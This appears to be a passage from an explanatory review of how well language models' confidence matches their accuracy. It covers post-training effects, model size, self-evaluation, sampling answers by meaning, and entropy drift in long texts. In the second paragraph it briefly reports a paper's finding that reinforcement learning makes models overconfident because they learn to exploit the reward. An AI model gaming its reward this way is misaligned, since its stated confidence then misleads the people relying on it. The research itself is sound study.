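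The explanation given there is that post-training distorts some answer options more than others. If a model gives the letter A too much probability, dividing all the scores by one number can't move probability specifically from A to C. When the researchers tested their own correction on Mistral-7B, the ECE was 31.4 points with one adjustment shared across the whole vocabulary and 8.2 with a separate adjustment for each token.

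Researchers disagree about which part of post-training worsens calibration. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on example instructions with good responses, a stage called instruction tuning. Calibration generally got worse, and more so the longer this training went on. Machine-written examples worsened it more than examples from volunteers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) afterwards made little difference. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that training on example responses gives well-calibrated confidence, while reinforcement learning causes overconfidence because the model learns to exploit the reward. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, also blame training on human preferences, which can make a model concentrate on one preferred answer and neglect the alternatives.

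Differences in set-up may explain part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues applied RLHF to a model that instruction tuning had already made less calibrated, and they trained only a small set of added parameters. In their instruction-tuning runs, training only added parameters harmed calibration less than updating the whole model.

### Retests of the size trend

Zhu and colleagues also retested the effect of size, using the eight Pythia base models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On MMLU with five solved examples, ECE fell steadily as size increased. Accuracy barely changed and stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing, so better answers can't explain the improvement. The larger models were better calibrated because they were less confident about questions they couldn't answer, but we can't infer from this whether size also helps models that know many of the answers. The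 trend also held for LLaMA-2, OPT and FLAN-T5, but the original LLaMA had outliers.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tests more capable models on MMLU, comparing a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The figures below for post-trained models come from prompting them in their usual chat format.

| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: ECE | Post-trained: accuracy | Post-trained: ECE |
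|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 6.6 | 69.1% | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 5.7 | 79.3% | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 4.3 | 73.0% | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 4.0 | 83.2% | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 6.2 | 58.1% | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 10.3 | 74.5% | 24.5 |

The larger base model was slightly better calibrated than the smaller one in two families and worse in the third, but these differences are probably too small to interpret. Of the 18 accuracies in the full results, 15 are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test used about five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of several points by chance. The set-up matters at least as much as size. *Calibration without Ground Truth* reported an ECE of 2.1 points for the same base Llama 8B on a revised version of MMLU, compared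 with 6.6 here.

Still, the base models' confidence seems to rise with their accuracy. The larger Gemma was right 23 percentage points more often than the smaller one, so if it had been only as confident as the smaller one, it would have been badly underconfident. Its ECE of 10.3 is far too low for that, so its confidence must have risen too.

The post-trained models improved much more with size, but mostly for a less interesting reason. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE. This comes to 97% for both Qwen models and 99 to 100% for both Gemma models. In these families the larger model was about as confident as the smaller one and simply right more often. For Llama, average confidence even rose, from 86% to 90%. (This calculation assumes that the ECE covers only the top answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE over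 all four options, but by that rule a model that always gives one option 100% and is right 58% of the time would score only 21 points, half of what Gemma 3 4B scored.)

The same thing happens when models state their confidence in words or numbers. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model and task, and ECE fell as models got larger because their accuracy rose towards their stated confidence.

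In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test, post-training raised ECE by an average of 13.1 points when they prompted the models before and after post-training in the same plain format. Switching to the chat format added another 2.7 points.

A broader comparison of post-trained models found no clear trend. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, without solved examples. Most were clearly overconfident, and the correlation between a model's accuracy and its calibration error was −0.21. The researchers conclude that calibration doesn't improve as models become more capable. That conclusion is too strong for a sample of 14 models, because the 95% range for the correlation, about −0.67 to 0.36, includes a substantial tendency for more accurate models to be better calibrated.

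Plaut and colleagues have much better evidence that the probabilities of more capable models are useful for ranking answers. GPT-4 Turbo gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 86% of the time. Falcon 7B, the least accurate model, did so 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Across the 14 models, this percentage had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. A user could therefore have a model decline to answer when its probability falls below a threshold, and they found that 20 questions with known answers were enough to choose a useful threshold.

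## Answers in the model's own words

Base models are also well calibrated when they answer short questions in their own words, provided we measure their confidence in a meaning rather than in one particular wording. This holds about equally well for small and large models. Base models are poorly calibrated when they reason step by step about mathematics. When models write long texts, their uncertainty rises above their log loss on human text, and increasing model size reduces this gap very little for prose.

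### One meaning, many wordings

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 30%, "It's Paris" 25%, "The capital of France is Paris" 15%, "Lyon" 20% and "Marseille" 10%. No single answer has more than 30%, but the chance that the model will name Paris is 70%. In general,

P(meaning) = Σ P(wording), summed over all wordings with that meaning.

The token probabilities give us each term of this sum, but there are too many possible wordings to list. Adding up a few paraphrases, as Jiang and colleagues did, covers only part of the sum. The probability of the first token can't replace the sum, because an answer that begins with "The" could go on to name any city.

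Uncertainty about wording can also be mistaken for uncertainty about the answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and computed the answers' entropy, which is their average negative log probability. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, entropy tended to be lower when their 52-billion-parameter model was right. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, entropy became a worse guide to success as models got larger. The larger models solved harder problems but often wrote many different correct programs for the same problem.

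### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues got around the problem by turning a free-form answer into a multiple-choice question. They first sample an answer from the model. In a second prompt, they show the model the question and this proposed answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. They call the probability of (A) P(True) and use it as the model's confidence. This probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer, because the model judges only the one it wrote.

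They tried this on trivia, arithmetic, missing words in stories, school mathematics problems and programming. When the prompt contained six hand-written examples of other questions but none from the task itself, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. The largest model gave nearly all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above 50%, whether they were right or wrong. Calibration became reasonably good when the prompt contained 20 examples from the task. These examples improved calibration more than they improved the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

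A model seems to have more difficulty judging its own answers than answers people wrote, since its own are ones it already assigned a high probability. Consistent with this, answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, at least for short answers.

Self-evaluation improved with model size in almost all cases. The calibration curves are weaker evidence that scale helps than this suggests, because the smaller models got nearly every arithmetic, school mathematics and programming question wrong. A model that is always wrong can be well calibrated by giving all its answers a probability near zero.

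Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, especially for the larger models, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. This shows that a model can learn to predict how likely its own answers are to be correct, which matters for the theory below. Because the predictions took extra training, they don't test the probabilities from pretraining.

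### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues (ICLR 2026) used sampling to measure the probability a model gives to each meaning. They gave each model five solved examples and a question, and sampled 50 answers at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They grouped the answers by meaning. If 35 of the 50 name Paris, in whatever words, the model's confidence in Paris is 70%. The largest group is the model's prediction, which counts as correct if it matches the reference answer.

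For short mathematical answers, a simple program could extract and compare the final numbers. For trivia answers and full sentences, another language model, Qwen3-14B, reduced each response to a short answer, and for trivia it also judged which answers meant the same. Mistakes at this stage would affect the result. For example, the measured confidence is too low if Qwen3-14B treats two equivalent wordings as different answers.

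Sampling also introduces a small bias in the other direction. If a model is evenly split between two answers, one will usually appear more often by chance, and the more frequent answer will make up about 56% of 50 samples on average. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) therefore distinguishes sample-based confidence from the model's true probability for a meaning, which a finite number of samples can only estimate.

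The experiments covered two mathematics sets, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was tested with two answer styles, a word or phrase and a full sentence, and on the mathematics sets also with step-by-step reasoning. Including the post-trained versions, there were more than 650 evaluations, each on up to 10,000 questions.

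Nearly all the base models, including models with less than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. To study scale more broadly, Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in, because developers often don't publish how much data and computing power they used. They found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among the base models that answered directly. So the improvement with size that several studies found on multiple-choice questions did not appear here.

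A small model can be calibrated even if it answers far fewer questions correctly than a large one. When asked the same SimpleQA question repeatedly, it can give many different answers, so that its most common answer makes up only a small share of them and is usually wrong.

### Predicting the answer before writing it

Nakkiran and colleagues explain why training on single tokens would produce calibrated confidence in the meaning of an answer by extending the argument that pretraining removes easily corrected errors. To lower its confidence in an answer, a model has to reduce the probability of every wording of it. Because it generates one token at a time, it has to do this through the probabilities of individual tokens.

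Suppose the model's answer to the question about France can begin with "Paris", "Lyon" or "The", and that 70% of the answers beginning with "The" go on to name Paris. To lower the overall confidence in Paris from 70% to 60%, the model should multiply the probability of "Paris" by 6/7 and that of "Lyon" by 4/3. It should leave "The" unchanged and make the correction later in the sentence, when it comes to name the city. The right adjustment for each token depends on how likely the answer is to end up as Paris after that token:

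new probability ∝ old probability × (1 + (c − 1) × g)

Here g is the probability that the answer will have the favoured meaning if the model chooses this token, and c sets the size of the correction. In the example, c is 9/14, the ratio of the new odds (3 to 2) to the old odds (7 to 3).

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the correction is simple to compute if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before writing any of them. The model doesn't need to identify which answer is right. But they have to assume that pretraining finds the correction.

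They tested the condition on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict immediately which answers the original model would give and how often. Where these predictions were good, the original model was well calibrated. They were poor when the original model reasoned step by step, and also when the 0.5-billion-parameter model answered in sentences, where it was poorly calibrated too. The last case suggests that size can matter if a model is too small to predict its own answers. But the test has only 15 data points, and much of the pattern comes from the contrast between reasoning and direct answers.

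The theory also requires questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect good calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions involve popular misconceptions.

### Step-by-step reasoning

When a model works through a mathematics problem, it usually can't predict its final answer until it has done the work, so it can't easily correct its confidence at the start. Base models that reasoned step by step were poorly calibrated on both mathematics sets, although the same models were well calibrated when they had to answer immediately.

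Surprisingly, the models were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem give the answer 42, while the other 20 contain mistakes and give various other numbers. The model's confidence in 42 is 60%. But on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, so accuracy on problems like this one was close to 100%, about 40 points higher than the model's confidence.

Part of this gap comes from using the most common of 50 answers as the prediction. If 42 is right and the model gives it 60% of the time, then 60% is a fair estimate of the chance that a single attempt is right, but it is far too low for the most common of 50 answers.

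Nakkiran and colleagues saw the calibration error of underconfident models shrink as accuracy approached 100%, but they doubt this pattern is robust. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

### Supervised and preference-tuned versions

Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated even when they answered directly, and they were usually overconfident. To find out which kind of training was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version trained on example responses, and that second version after further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

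The base model and the version trained on example responses were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because training on example responses still minimises log loss and DPO does not. It also supports those in the earlier dispute who blame preference training and reinforcement learning for miscalibration, rather than training on example responses. But this is only one comparison, and the theory allows for a model to stay calibrated after preference training.

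### Drift in long texts

A short answer gives a model few chances to go wrong. Cao and colleagues studied what happens over hundreds of tokens, using a measure called entropy calibration. A model is entropy-calibrated if its average uncertainty over text it generates equals its log loss on human text:

average of −log P(token) on its own text = average of −log P(token) on human text

The model's text tends to become incoherent if the left side is too high and repetitive if it is too low.

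The study tested base models from four families, with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles (WikiText), stories (WritingPrompts) and solutions to programming problems (CodeContests). Each model read 128 tokens of a human text and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text went on, the models' log loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly. On their own continuations, their entropy kept rising, well above the log loss. For Wikipedia articles and stories, entropy rose at similar rates in small and large models, but for code it rose more slowly in larger ones.

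To explain this, Cao and colleagues analysed a simple model that learns only how often each token occurs. Token frequencies follow a power law, in which the i-th most common token has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. When α is 1, the thousandth most common token is 1,000 times rarer than the most common one, and when α is 1.5 it is about 32,000 times rarer. A lower α means a heavier tail, so rare tokens make up more of the text.

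The simple model behaves normally until it generates a token that it saw only once in training. This derails it, and its entropy is higher from then on. If the training data contain m tokens, the chance of generating such a token at each step is proportional to

m^(1/α − 1)

For the stories, α is 1.114, so the exponent is 1/1.114 − 1, or about −0.10. Cutting the error to a tenth would take about 10^10 times as much data. For code, α is 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, so the same reduction would take 1,000 times as much data. More data helps little when the tail is heavy because a larger dataset also contains new rare items that appear only once.

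Cao and colleagues then fitted exponents to the real models' errors:

| Dataset | α | Predicted exponent | Fitted: Llama 2, Pythia | Fitted: Llama 3, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText | 0.918 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| WritingPrompts | 1.114 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| CodeContests | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

The fitted exponents are consistent with the main prediction that code improves faster than prose. On prose, with an exponent of −0.13, going from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters would cut the error roughly in half, which is a small improvement for a model 144 times as large. On code, with an exponent of −0.35, the same increase would cut the error by more than 80%.

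The match with the formula is looser than it appears in the table. The formula uses the amount of data and the fits use the number of parameters, so comparing them assumes that the two grow together. They don't in Pythia, where every model was trained on the same amount of text. The formula also assumes an unlimited vocabulary, which requires α to be above 1, so its prediction for WikiText means little beyond "no improvement". Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish a relationship between α and the exponent. They suspect that the newer families do better because of changes in their training data, but most of the developers haven't published the details.

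### How a calibrated model can still drift

These results are consistent with the low next-token errors on human text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had the models predict each token from the human text before it, so a slightly wrong prediction didn't affect the next one. When a model generates text, each token it picks becomes part of the context, and an odd choice can lead to a kind of text that was rare in its training data.

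Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance at each step of choosing a token that derails it, and that its entropy is then 1 nat higher for the rest of the text. This flaw is very hard to detect on human text, because it misplaces only 0.1% of the probability. But after the model generates 100 tokens, about 10% of texts have derailed, and after 1,000 tokens 63% have. At that point, entropy averaged across texts is 0.63 nats too high.

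This kind of growth is possible in theory. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier result that a model with a small, fixed error per token can have an entropy error that grows with the square root of the number of tokens. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a bound for whole texts that grows at about the same rate when divided by text length. Both results are worst cases, so they don't predict how large the drift will be.

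Testing next-token calibration on the model's own text wouldn't reveal the drift either. A program draws each token according to the model's probabilities, so tokens with a probability of 70% will appear 70% of the time, even if the text has become nonsense. Entropy calibration detects the drift because it compares the model's text with human text, but it doesn't measure knowledge. A model that ignores its context never drifts, since nothing it writes can affect its next prediction.

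Developers limit drift by lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. In Cao and colleagues' tests, lower temperatures reduced entropy, but they also raised log loss on human text and made the models' output less varied. The temperature that removed the excess entropy was similar for models of different sizes. Instruction tuning had a similar drawback, and it left the largest models with too little entropy instead of too much.

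Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off can be avoided in principle. Their method predicts how uncertain the rest of the text will be after each possible next token, then lowers the probability of tokens that lead to very uncertain continuations. This removes the drift without raising log loss. The method is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

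Their proof also implies that this adjustment could lower a drifting model's log loss on human text. If pretraining makes every correction that is easy to learn and worthwhile, as Nakkiran and colleagues assume, this one must either be hard to learn or lower the loss very little. Predicting whether a short answer will name Paris is much easier than predicting how uncertain the next thousand tokens will be.
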